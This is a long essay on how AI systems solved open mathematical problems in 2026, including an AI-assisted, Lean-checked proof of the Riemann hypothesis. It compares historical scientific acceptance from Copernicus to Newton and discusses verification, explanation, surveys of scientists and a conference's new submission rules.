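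He describes a stricter standard, the Birch Test, named after Bryan Birch. An AI discovery passes if it is automatic, meaning no person chooses the data or the algorithm, interpretable by an expert, and non-trivial, meaning it matters to other researchers. He thought in late 2025 that no result had passed and that only three, including murmurations, had come close. PatternMiner goes further on the first requirement, but people still set its goals and had to redirect it. The third requirement depends on what other people do afterwards, so it can't be judged when a result first appears. Murmurations meet it well, with about a dozen papers by others and a theorem in a leading journal within a few years.

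A test on historical data would be quicker. A remark by He and colleagues about Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer suggests one. Researchers could give a system the solution counts available in about 1960, without the later theory, and record every pattern it proposes. It would be useful to know how many other patterns the system ranked above the one that became a Millennium Prize problem.

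## Open problems solved by AI and how well the proofs are understood

When Tao spoke to Patel in March 2026, AI had solved few problems that mathematicians cared much about. By the end of November it had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians needed only days to understand some of the results in between, but in early December nobody could yet explain the whole Riemann proof.

### Where AI stood in March

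Tao told Patel that nearly all of the 50 or so Erdős problems AI had helped to solve by then had hardly any literature on them. Typically, Erdős had mentioned the problem once or twice, a few people had perhaps tried it casually, and the solution combined an obscure technique with a known result. Models solved such problems without help for about a month, and then the unaided solutions stopped. Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every remaining problem at once, and none had produced a new solution by AI alone.

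Tao expected the success rate in systematic sweeps, 1% or 2% per problem, to carry over to famous problems. He thought some AI would get lucky and find a shortcut that everyone had missed, and that people who then tried the tool on their own favourite problems would mostly fail.

He compared the models to machines that can jump two metres, released at night in a mountain range. They clear the low walls and fall back from the high ones. They can't stop at a handhold partway up, pull other people up and jump again from there. The models also forget what they did when a session ends. Patel saw a more hopeful side, which is that once models can clear walls of a given height, they can clear every wall of that height, because people can run as many copies as they can pay for.

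Tao doubted that letting an AI attempt the Riemann hypothesis alone was the right approach. Zador recalls in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that Tao thought such a problem would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas nobody had connected before.

### From May to October

The first big result came in May, when an AI system disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with unit spacing, each inner point has four neighbours at distance one, which makes about two pairs per point. Shrinking the grid until a distance of 5 becomes the unit gives each inner point twelve such neighbours, because 3² + 4² = 5², which makes about six pairs per point. Better choices of distance raise this number without limit, but very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better,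 so that for any exponent above one, such as 1.01, the number of pairs stays below n to that power once n is large enough. The AI system proved that for some exponent above one, the best arrangements exceed this bound for arbitrarily large n.

The First Proof project then reported on its second batch of ten unpublished research problems. Seven of them received a passing answer from at least one AI system.

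In July AI found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which the German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939. The conjecture is about maps that move points by polynomial formulas, such as the one that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y). You can undo this map with another polynomial formula, by subtracting y² again. Its Jacobian determinant, which measures how much the map stretches areas near each point, is 1 everywhere. Keller's conjecture was that you can always undo a polynomial map in this way if its determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere. If the coordinates can be complex numbers, any counterexample must send two different points to the same place. To check one, you work out a determinant and substitute two points. Mathematicians absorbed the July example within days, and Tao published his own digestion of it. ("Digestion" is his word for the work by which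 a community understands a result and absorbs it into its theory.)

In August Anthropic published a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. It had asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself, and Claude failed but proved along the way that at least two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line where the real part is 1/2. The paper (Claude 2026) credits a member of staff with posing the problem and guiding the work, and two Anthropic mathematicians with independently rederiving the argument. Arguments of this general type can't get much past 68%, so refining this one couldn't produce a full proof. It was still the kind of partial progress on a very hard problem that Tao had said in March AI was bad at making.

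On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The announcement set off an argument about how much credit belonged to people and how much to machines (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026, *After Math*). Tristan Buckmaster, one of the mathematicians involved, called it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", comparing it to the computer's 1997 victory over the world chess champion.

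On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, most of them from a single prompt.

| Test | Problems | Result |
|---|---|---|
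| Sweeps of Erdős's problems, as of March | about 1,100 | 1% to 2% success on a given problem |
| First Proof, second batch | 10 | 7 passed by at least one system |
| OpenAI's October collection | about 4,000 | 372 solved or advanced (9%) |

The three rates measure different things. First Proof's figure pools several systems, so possibly no single system solved all seven problems, and the mathematicians who set the problems knew that they could be solved. OpenAI's figure includes partial progress, and the company chose the problems. Even so, 9% from mostly single attempts is a large change from March, when sweeps of the remaining Erdős problems were finding nothing new. The model made no reported progress on more than 3,600 problems. Readers need that number to judge the 372 fairly, and Tao's complaint was about announcements that leave it out and list only successes.

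### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are related to the zeta function and are used to study primes by the remainder they leave when divided by a fixed number. The release consisted of a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean.

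Alpöge started from an idea used on an easier version of the problem. In the 1960s the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove a limit on the number of solutions an equation can have modulo a prime, the kind of limit Hasse had proved for elliptic curves. He built a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it is zero ten times at each solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. Finding the repeats requires derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives, so there was no obvious way to use the method on ordinary primes.

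One result in OpenAI's October collection ruled out Siegel zeros, which are hypothetical zeros of Dirichlet L-functions very close to 1. Alpöge recognised the argument as Stepanov's method without the repeats. Tao posted a sketch of the proof on 19 October. The next day, in *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invited people to explore the argument with AI by trying it on the tenth discriminant problem, an older question closely connected to Siegel zeros. He wanted to find out whether AI could improve people's understanding of the mathematics instead of replacing it.

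Alpöge says that he steered the work towards the right analogy and that Claude then went far ahead of him. He singled out Claude's proposal to imitate repeated zeros with a chain of theta lifts, each lift taking the place of one repeat. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns one highly symmetrical function into another. For a sum over numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts, or about a thousand when X is 1,000,000.

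*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted OpenAI's single prompts with the months of repeated, expert work that Alpöge did with Claude. Zador compares the approach to Deep Blue, which won by searching through moves much more deeply than any person could. On that comparison, it would be a much larger version of the search that Patel attributed to Kepler. Alpöge's account describes something closer to Euler's method, in which an analogy with a simpler case suggests what to try. Such accounts can be misleading, since Kepler's own book on Mars doesn't follow the route he actually took. Alpöge published a dated timeline compiled by Claude, but the full record of the sessions would show more about how the work was done, as Kepler's letters to Fabricius did for his.

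### What the proof says about primes

The last part of the argument needs only a little arithmetic to follow. Give every power of a prime p the weight ln p and every other number the weight 0, so 2, 4 and 8 each weigh 0.693 and 6 weighs nothing. For a number y, multiply the weight of each n up to y by y/n − 1, and add up the results. Then let

G(y) = that sum − y ln y + 1.57722y

For y = 10 this is 9.1145 − 23.0259 + 15.7722, or 1.8608.

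Like Riemann's count of primes, G(y) has an exact formula with one wave for each zero of the zeta function. Each wave grows like y to the power of its zero's real part. The other terms are 1.8379 (the natural logarithm of 2π) and a tiny remainder. If every zero has real part 1/2, the waves add up to at most about 0.0462√y, which is 0.146 for y = 10. The actual difference, 1.8608 − 1.8379, is 0.023.

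If one zero had real part 0.8, its wave would eventually grow to the size of y to the power 0.8 and break through any ceiling such as y to the power 0.55. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, explains that the proof establishes a ceiling of this kind. The proof combines many sums like G so that the wave from a stray zero can't cancel out, then shows that the combined sum stays below x to a power just above 1/2 for every x between Y and Y to the power 1.5, for values of Y as large as you like. It doesn't need a floor as well, because the wave swings both up and down and would break the ceiling on its way up.

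So no zero can have a real part greater than 1/2. Zeros off the line come in pairs symmetric about it, so none can have a real part less than 1/2 either.

Almost all the difficulty is in proving the ceiling. That proof uses the chains of theta lifts and some of the most technically demanding tools in modern number theory. Torres quotes the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

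### Why mathematicians trusted it within a day

The Lean and Mathlib communities gave four reasons for their confidence on 21 November. Experts had written and vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same exported proof. Two independent programs confirmed that the theorem at the end of the code was exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers accepted the export, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof.

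Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also ran his own tests. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that the final theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that a second checker checked all 1,484,729 declarations behind them and found no errors.

J. L. Nielsen nevertheless argued in a manuscript dated the day of the release that the proof was invalid because some of its intermediate conditions are trivially true. An independent audit, *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), examined this objection. A trivial condition in the middle of a proof does no harm, because if Lean has checked that P implies Q, and P is always true, then Q is always true too. A trivial condition in the final statement could make the theorem mean much less than it appears to, but that statement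 came from Mathlib.

### The 250,000 pages and the 940 pages

Alpöge wrote in his note that he was releasing only Lean code because a written version was more than 250,000 pages long and nobody could have read it. Three days later he admitted that the figure was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he had deliberately made the document as long as he could, and that it was really about 60,000 pages. Alpöge guessed that most of it would prove unnecessary. There was still no readable proof, and he admitted that he had not yet mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

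A separate 940-page proof appeared on the same day. Alessandro Masullo had written it over many years without AI. Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted the draft a year earlier than planned, although his colleague Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added a note that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, by Masullo's own account, the manuscript was far from ready.

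Mathematicians trusted Alpöge's code, which they couldn't read, over Masullo's draft. The draft is easier to learn from, and if its problems can be fixed, it might one day explain more than the code does. But a reader has to judge each of its steps, and even a specialist with months to spend can miss a gap.

### What people could explain by early December

Tao (2026) announced the Riemann proof and two other results in a blog post, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, and ranked the three by how well they were understood. The best understood was a proof that a fluid without friction can develop infinite speeds or swirling in a finite time, with no outside force stirring it. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written that proof for people to read, with heavy use of AI. Second was the same result for a fluid with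 friction. Its strategy was broadly clear, and experts had expected it to work. The strategy is to use a computer to build an approximate solution that keeps its shape as it shrinks, then prove that an exact solution lies close to it. The paper still needed a proper write-up. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only as code.

A readable paper doesn't always explain the proof that the computer checked. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written proof. Lean has therefore not checked the argument that readers of the paper study.

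The Riemann proof began to shrink within days. Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Pruned or Rewritten?*, compared three versions.

| Version | Date | Files | Lines of Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original release | 20 November | 175,187 | 17,374,215 |
| Volunteers' tidied version | 25 November | 47,885 | 14,583,569 |
| Condensed version | 26 November | 802 | 478,591 |

The condensed version is based on a rewriting by Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic. Takamatsu and colleagues found that the original contained little unused material: deleting everything the main theorems don't depend on would have removed only 2.8% of the tidied version's declarations, measured in lines. Of the 26,018 declarations in the condensed version, 47 match one in the tidied version by name and statement, so the shorter proof is almost entirely new text, not a summary of the first.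 It is still hard to read, and Sernau writes that no mathematician has read it through. An even more compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code, and Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted it.

People have also tried to write the argument in ordinary mathematics. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and extended it to 265 pages the next day, with help from three AI models. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one inequality, but that inequality rests on thirteen hypotheses that the guide does not prove. On 2 December, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation that tests a sum over primes only at the fourth powers 1, 16, 81, 256 and so on, which are enough to reveal any zero with a real part above 1/2. Holtz also assumes the main arithmetic estimate without proving it.

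Both stop at about the same place. People can explain why a ceiling on the sums would prove the hypothesis, but they can't yet explain in ordinary mathematics why the ceiling holds. The proof has drawn wide interest. Takamatsu and colleagues count at least 89 preprints in the first six days, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on it. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, calls the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt". Three mathematicians have already proposed a collaborative project to write a readable proof.

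### Kepler's stage or Newton's?

The Jacobian counterexample doesn't closely resemble either Kepler's work or Newton's. It is most like the discovery of Neptune, which broke Bode's law without explaining why the other planets fit it. The counterexample was easy to check, but one map that can't be inverted doesn't show which maps can be, so Tao's work to understand it was still useful.

Like Newton's theorem about ellipses, the Riemann proof showed that a known pattern follows from accepted assumptions. Riemann had proposed the pattern in 1859, and computers had confirmed it for trillions of zeros. As with several other results of 2026, this reversed the roles in Patel's comparison, because a person had found the pattern and a machine did most of the proving.

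But Newton's readers also got an argument they could apply to other forces and bodies. So far the Riemann proof has given mathematicians certainty, which is useful because many published theorems assume the hypothesis or its generalized form. It has not yet given them a method they can apply elsewhere. In that respect they are closer to Kepler's readers in 1619, who could calculate with his third law but had no good explanation for why it held.

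A closer parallel is Halley's visit to Newton in August 1684, though Halley had to take Newton's word that a proof existed, while anyone with a large enough computer could check Alpöge's theorem. The explanation came later in Newton's case too. Tao told Patel that Newton's work spread widely only a couple of decades afterwards, when other scientists explained it more simply.

### Which of Tao's statements held up

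Tao's description of AI in March seems to have been accurate, but it was out of date within months. The pause in AI solutions that he took for a plateau ended with the unit-distance result in May. He also misjudged how soon the Riemann hypothesis would be proved. According to Zador, he said on a podcast in October that it was still out of reach and needed something beyond current AI, and he predicted that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. The proof came five weeks later. Forecasters were also wrong, though by less. Mowshowitz quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noted that a week before the proof they still expected it in 2035.

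His doubt about an autonomous attempt has held up better. The only attempt on record that resembles one was in August, when Claude had some guidance but fell short. In November an expert chose the analogy and guided the work for weeks. This doesn't show that Claude needed him, because OpenAI's model solved many other problems from one prompt, and nobody has reported giving a late-2026 model the hypothesis and leaving it alone.

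Tao was partly right that these tools don't build on partial progress. The Riemann proof did build on the argument about Siegel zeros, but a mathematician had to see how the argument could be used and take it from one company's model to another's. Patel's prediction that models would solve every problem of a given difficulty as soon as they reached that level has come only partly true, since OpenAI's model solved hundreds of problems in one sweep but made no reported progress on thousands more.

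It is too early to judge his remark that the hypothesis would need new mathematics or a new connection. Zador writes that, as far as mathematicians can tell, the proof needed no new kind of mathematics. But it may well have made a new connection by using chains of theta lifts in place of Stepanov's repeated zeros. How important that connection is depends on whether the chains remain as people simplify the proof, and Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow.

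## How new results are checked, explained and accepted

Mathematicians trusted the Riemann proof within a day, before anyone could explain it. Astronomers after Copernicus, by contrast, could explain their theories in detail, but the tests took from four years to three centuries.

### Copernicus and Ptolemy

Copernicus published his Sun-centred system in 1543. Tao told Patel that its predictions were worse than Ptolemy's, but historians have found little difference in accuracy. Owen Gingerich compared sixteenth-century almanacs calculated from the two systems and found errors of about the same size, reaching roughly five degrees for Mars. But when Jupiter passed Saturn in August 1563, the Ptolemaic tables were wrong by about a month and the Copernican ones by a few days.

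This is partly because a planet lies in the same direction from us whether the Earth circles the Sun or the Sun circles the Earth. Copernicus also reused many of Ptolemy's observations.

Copernicus's system had the advantage of explaining more than Ptolemy's. Planets sometimes seem to move backwards through the stars. Ptolemy gave each planet an extra circle to produce this, whereas in Copernicus's system it happens when the Earth overtakes another planet or a faster planet overtakes the Earth. Copernicus's system also determines the planets' relative distances, which Ptolemy's did not. For example, Venus never appears more than about 46° from the Sun. When it reaches that angle, our line of sight just touches its orbit and so meets the line from Venus to the Sun at a right angle. Venus's distance from the Sun is therefore sin 46°, or about 0.72, times ours.

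The historian Robert Westman could identify only ten people who accepted Copernicus's system as a true description of the world between 1543 and 1600. Copernicans had to explain why the stars showed no yearly shift as the Earth moved. Brahe looked for this shift and found none. He thought that bright stars looked about two arcminutes wide, and a star that looks wider than its yearly shift must be wider than the Earth's orbit. Brahe considered that absurd. His reasoning was sound, but the widths were an optical illusion.

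In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Venus goes through a full set of phases, as the Moon does. Ptolemy's system doesn't allow that, but Brahe's compromise does. In it, the planets circle the Sun and the Sun circles a stationary Earth.

### The transit of Mercury

Kepler published his *Rudolphine Tables* in 1627 and two years later announced that Mercury would cross the face of the Sun on 7 November 1631. He died a year before the transit. Pierre Gassendi observed it from Paris, though Mercury looked so small that he first took it for a sunspot. Kepler's tables had predicted Mercury's position to within a quarter of a degree, while the Copernican tables were off by about five degrees.

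This test was quick and clear, but it tested the ellipse, the area law and Kepler's measurements all at once. Afterwards, most astronomers still used substitutes for the area law, and almost nobody adopted his magnetic physics. The tables weren't perfect either. In 1639 Jeremiah Horrocks watched Venus cross the Sun, a transit Kepler had failed to predict.

### The shape of the Earth and the return of a comet

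Newton published the *Principia* in 1687. Huygens and Leibniz objected that he gave no mechanism for a force acting across empty space, but he did make a prediction that could be checked by measurement. He calculated that the Earth's spin makes it wider at the equator than from pole to pole, by one part in 230. Huygens, who did not believe that every particle attracts every other, calculated one part in 578. A French survey under Jacques Cassini suggested instead that the Earth was longer from pole to pole.

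The French Academy of Sciences sent expeditions to Peru in 1735 and Lapland in 1736 to measure the length of one degree of latitude, the distance north over which the vertical turns by one degree. If the Earth is flattened, it curves less near the poles, so a degree is longer there. The surveyors found 57,438 toises in Lapland and 56,753 near the equator (a toise is about 1.95 metres), a difference of 1.2%. The difference would be about 1.1% with Newton's value for the flattening and about 0.4% with Huygens's.

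This looked decisive partly because of luck. Swedish surveyors measured the Lapland degree again in 1801–03 and found that the earlier result was more than 200 toises too long. With their measurement, the difference falls to about 0.8%, midway between the two predictions. The Earth is flattened by one part in 298, and Newton's estimate was too large because he assumed a uniform density.

Newton's theory also seemed to fail a test for sixty years, because it gave only half the observed rate at which the Moon's orbit turns. In 1747 the French mathematician Alexis Clairaut got the same answer with better methods and proposed adding a small term to the law of gravity. Two years later he found that he had wrongly dropped terms from his calculation. With those terms included, the plain inverse-square law gave the full rate.

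Clairaut then calculated when a comet would return. Edmond Halley had noticed in 1705 that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 followed similar paths, and predicted that the same comet would return around the end of 1758. Clairaut, Joseph-Jérôme de Lalande and Nicole-Reine Lepaute worked out by hand how far Jupiter and Saturn would delay it. In November 1758 Clairaut announced that it would pass closest to the Sun in mid-April, give or take a month, and it did so on 13 March.

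### Why quick tests did not decide

| Prediction | Published | Test | Result | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The stars shift as the Earth moves | 1543 | Shift of the star 61 Cygni | 1838 | 295 |
| Kepler's position for Mercury | 1627 | Mercury crosses the Sun | 1631 | 4 |
| The Earth is flattened | 1687 | Degree measured in Lapland | 1737 | 50 |
| Halley's comet returns | 1705 | An astronomer sees it | 1758 | 53 |

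Friedrich Bessel measured the shift of 61 Cygni as about a third of an arcsecond, nearly 400 times smaller than a typical error in Brahe's observations. In the 1720s, James Bradley had found other evidence of the Earth's motion while looking for the same kind of shift. He noticed that starlight seems to come from a slightly different direction as the Earth moves, much as rain seems to slant towards someone who is running. By then nearly all astronomers accepted that the Earth moves.

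Better methods of reasoning would have shortened only some of these delays. A modern computer could do Clairaut's calculations almost instantly, but astronomers would still have had to wait for the comet to return. Bessel needed better telescopes. When a test failed, as with the Moon, astronomers couldn't tell at first whether the law or the calculation was wrong.

Astronomers were persuaded mainly by what they could do with the new theories. Kepler's tables were the best available, and Newton's single law covered the planets, falling stones, the tides and comets. But a theory could explain a lot and still be wrong. Descartes's vortices explained why all the planets go round the Sun in the same direction, which Newton's law does not, and Kepler's nested solids explained why there were six planets. The successful theories kept giving correct answers to questions their inventors had not considered,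 and it took decades to find that out.

### From proof to textbook

Tao gave a public lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 and turned it into an essay, *Mathematics in the age of AI*. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI will soon do a good share of research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from it. If the goal is to solve as many problems as possible, they will get many wrong solutions. Tao adds requirements one at a time until he has five stages:

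1. Someone solves the problem.
2. Someone verifies the solution.
3. Someone explains it clearly.
4. Other mathematicians digest it, accept it and publish it.
5. It becomes part of the standard theory, in the form that students learn.

The last stage is the slowest, and Tao considers it the most valuable. A result rarely enters the textbooks with its first proof.

Mathematicians could once judge progress by the first stage alone, because solving a hard problem usually also produced new techniques and trained students. Tao expects this to fail because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. He argues that AI makes this more likely because generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, and AI companies have a financial incentive to produce results they can advertise.

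Explanations can go wrong in the same way. When mathematicians write up their own work, an apology or an unusually careful lemma usually marks the hard parts. An AI system can write the easy and hard steps equally smoothly, which makes a proof pleasant to read but difficult to learn from. Tao reproduces a page by the mathematician Jean Bourgain that Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such pages.

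Journals, prizes and hiring committees developed in what Tao calls an era of proof scarcity. In an era of proof abundance, proofs will arrive faster than people can check them, checked proofs faster than anyone can explain them, and good papers faster than referees can read them. He therefore wants mathematicians to get less prestige for proving a result first and more for digesting it.

He proposes that authors publish a result only if they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it that properly credits earlier work. He considers a proof that nobody can explain incomplete, even if a computer has verified it, and by that standard the Riemann proof is still incomplete.

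Tao recommends the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics as a starting point for policy. It grew out of a 2025 workshop in the Netherlands and was published in June 2026 with the endorsement of the International Mathematical Union. Its 23 recommendations include disclosing the tools used, making papers easier to review, actively searching for the people whose ideas an AI system has used, and allowing only people to be authors. The declaration is voluntary, and its effect on practice is not yet clear.

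A formal proof covers only part of the second stage. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey whose senior authors include Tao, points out that Lean can accept a correct proof of a mistranslated statement and can't check whether the result is new.

### Does a proof need a reader?

Mathematicians already use theorems whose proofs nobody can hold in their head. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, mentions the classification of finite simple groups and the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions match. He thinks mathematicians may use many more results they have verified but only partly understand.

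Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem in 1976 with a computer that checked far more cases than a person could. Others could repeat the computer's calculation, but nobody could read it from beginning to end. Enayat (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*, connects the dispute that followed with Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that people must be able to take in a proof and recognise it when someone reproduces it.

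In 1611 Kepler suggested that no arrangement of equal balls fills more space than a greengrocer's pile of oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998 that relied heavily on computation. After years of work, a panel of referees said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales and a large team then wrote a formal proof, which they finished in 2014. It removed the remaining doubt but did not make the theorem easier to understand.

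Chess engines provide an argument against Tao's rule. Players routinely accept an engine's evaluation of a position without knowing the reason for it. Computers have also solved every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate. No grandmaster can explain those moves, but nobody calls the solution incomplete. If we only want to know whether a theorem is true, it seems we should also accept a verified proof that nobody can explain.

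The comparison is weaker if we want a proof to do more than establish that a statement is true. Enayat draws on the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who argued in 1999 that proofs carry the methods and connections that mathematicians use on other problems. Rav imagined a machine called PYTHIAGORA that would show at once whether any statement was true. He thought it would be fatal to mathematics, because people would stop having the ideas that come from trying to prove things. The effect would depend on whether the machine gave people only answers or also proofs, and the Riemann code contains a full argument that they can study and simplify.

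Weinreich rejects the role that Tao offers mathematicians. In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* (Weinreich, 2026), he argues against using AI in mathematics at all. He says that people understand mathematics best by writing it up themselves, that checking large numbers of machine proofs will be too boring to earn much prestige, and that companies will soon automate the checking too. When Tao published his explanation of the Jacobian counterexample, he disclosed that it reported thoughts he had obtained from AI. Weinreich compares this to a novice who plays two grandmasters at once and is certain of one win or two draws, but only by copying each one's moves against the other.

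This objection is fair for some digestion of proofs, though someone who relays a proof can also learn from it. Researchers could test it by checking whether mathematicians who digest a proof with AI can later use its method on a problem of their own. Weinreich would replace authorship with a kind of co-ownership, open to anyone who can show that they fully understand a paper. This is close to Tao's rule about the talk, although Weinreich and Tao disagree about almost everything else.

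Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, is more optimistic than either of them. He objects to reducing "AI for mathematics" to asking a language model for proofs and then looking for something left for people to do. He thinks neural networks that find patterns, programs that search for examples and carefully built formal libraries could all open new areas of mathematics, but they get far less money. He also recalls that mathematicians have despaired before. In 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel compared the author of an abstract textbook on number theory to a pig in a beautiful garden, and feared that mathematics would perish by the end of the century. Mathematics survived, but the abstract methods Siegel disliked were still carried out by people.

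### An earlier dispute about guesses and proofs

In 1993 the mathematical physicist Arthur Jaffe and the topologist Frank Quinn published a proposal in the *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* for handling mathematical claims that lacked rigorous proofs. Physicists were then producing striking claims of this kind. Jaffe and Quinn called such work "theoretical mathematics" and compared the role of proof to that of experiment in physics. They welcomed the ideas but worried that once somebody had claimed a result without proving it, nobody else would get much credit for the proof. They wanted authors to label guesses as conjectures, and they wanted whoever supplied the proof to get a large share of the credit.

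One of their cautionary examples was William Thurston, who had conjectured that three-dimensional spaces can be cut into pieces with standard geometries. He had proved a large part of this without publishing all the details. Thurston replied in 1994 that mathematicians should ask how they help people understand mathematics. In a passage that Tao quotes, he wrote that they are not trying to meet "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs".

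Thurston's evidence came from his own career. As a young man he proved many theorems about foliations, which are ways of filling a space with layers, like the pages of a book. Within a few years people were leaving the field, and some were advising students to avoid it because he was leaving little to prove. When he turned to three-dimensional spaces, he spent much of his time on lectures and notes and left many of the proofs to others, and the subject grew.

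This is one man's recollection, and people may have left foliations for other reasons. But it suggests that correct proofs can drive people out of a field if they arrive too fast for others to take part. Tao expressed a similar worry in September about AI using up promising problems.

In 1993, when insights were coming faster than proofs, Jaffe and Quinn wanted more credit for the people who prove what others have guessed. By 2026 proofs were coming faster than insights, and Tao wants more credit for the people who explain what machines have proved. Both proposals depend on persuading mathematicians to value the work of proving or explaining a result that another person or a machine reached first.

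### What researchers report

Scientists outside mathematics also have more ideas than they can test. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science* (2026). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Respondents estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking the AI's output.

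These answers fit Tao's account of ideas outrunning verification, but there are reasons to be careful with them. The scientists came from online panels, which may attract frequent users of AI. Sina's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026) ("MIT and Google release a major report") explains that the question about the backlog asked for a comparison with three years earlier. Few people keep a count of their untested ideas. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not look at the quality of the hypotheses, and a longer backlog would matter little if the added ideas were poor.

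People can also be wrong about their own productivity. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI, yet estimated afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI in 2026, but the trial does show that people can sincerely believe a tool sped them up when it slowed them down. The survey is better evidence about how researchers experience their work and about choices they know they have made than about their productivity. For example, nearly half of them said that AI encouraged them to choose safer projects.

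Records of people's behaviour avoid some of these problems. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. When exploring possible directions, scientists often asked the AI what to investigate, but when working on a specific question, they usually supplied the question themselves. They asked for clarification, checks or changes after about a third of their requests. The logs don't record how often they checked answers in other ways, such as by experiment.

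The same study found that 98% of survey respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) reports that the survey covered 250 people, who were asked to imagine a discovery that would take ten years without AI. The figure is a forecast by people who had chosen to use ChatGPT in their research.

Codreanu hopes that AI will help scientists choose which hypotheses to test, but for now it may approve too many to narrow the choice. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists judged how novel, testable and probable a set of hypotheses were, some from their own papers and some proposed by AI. The AI judges seldom rejected one.

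Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* gives an example of how much choosing between explanations depends on testing. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 he described the problem to an AI agent called Co-Scientist, which returned five explanations within two days and ranked the right one first. Penadés knew it was right because his team had already done the experiments. Without them, he would have had five plausible explanations and a good reason to test the top-ranked one first.

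### A conference changes its rules

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions to each of the two editions before 2027. For 2027, its programme committee introduced experimental rules for accepting papers. The committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that it did so because AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them.

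No author may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, so readers can see who submitted a careless paper. Each paper needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

The video is a practical version of Tao's rule that authors should be able to give a talk. It is easier to pass than a live talk, because nobody can interrupt with a question and an author could rehearse an explanation that AI had written. In November the public list had 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number. The limit of five papers per person does not restrict how many people submit, and the committee still has to find enough reviewers to read all the submissions.
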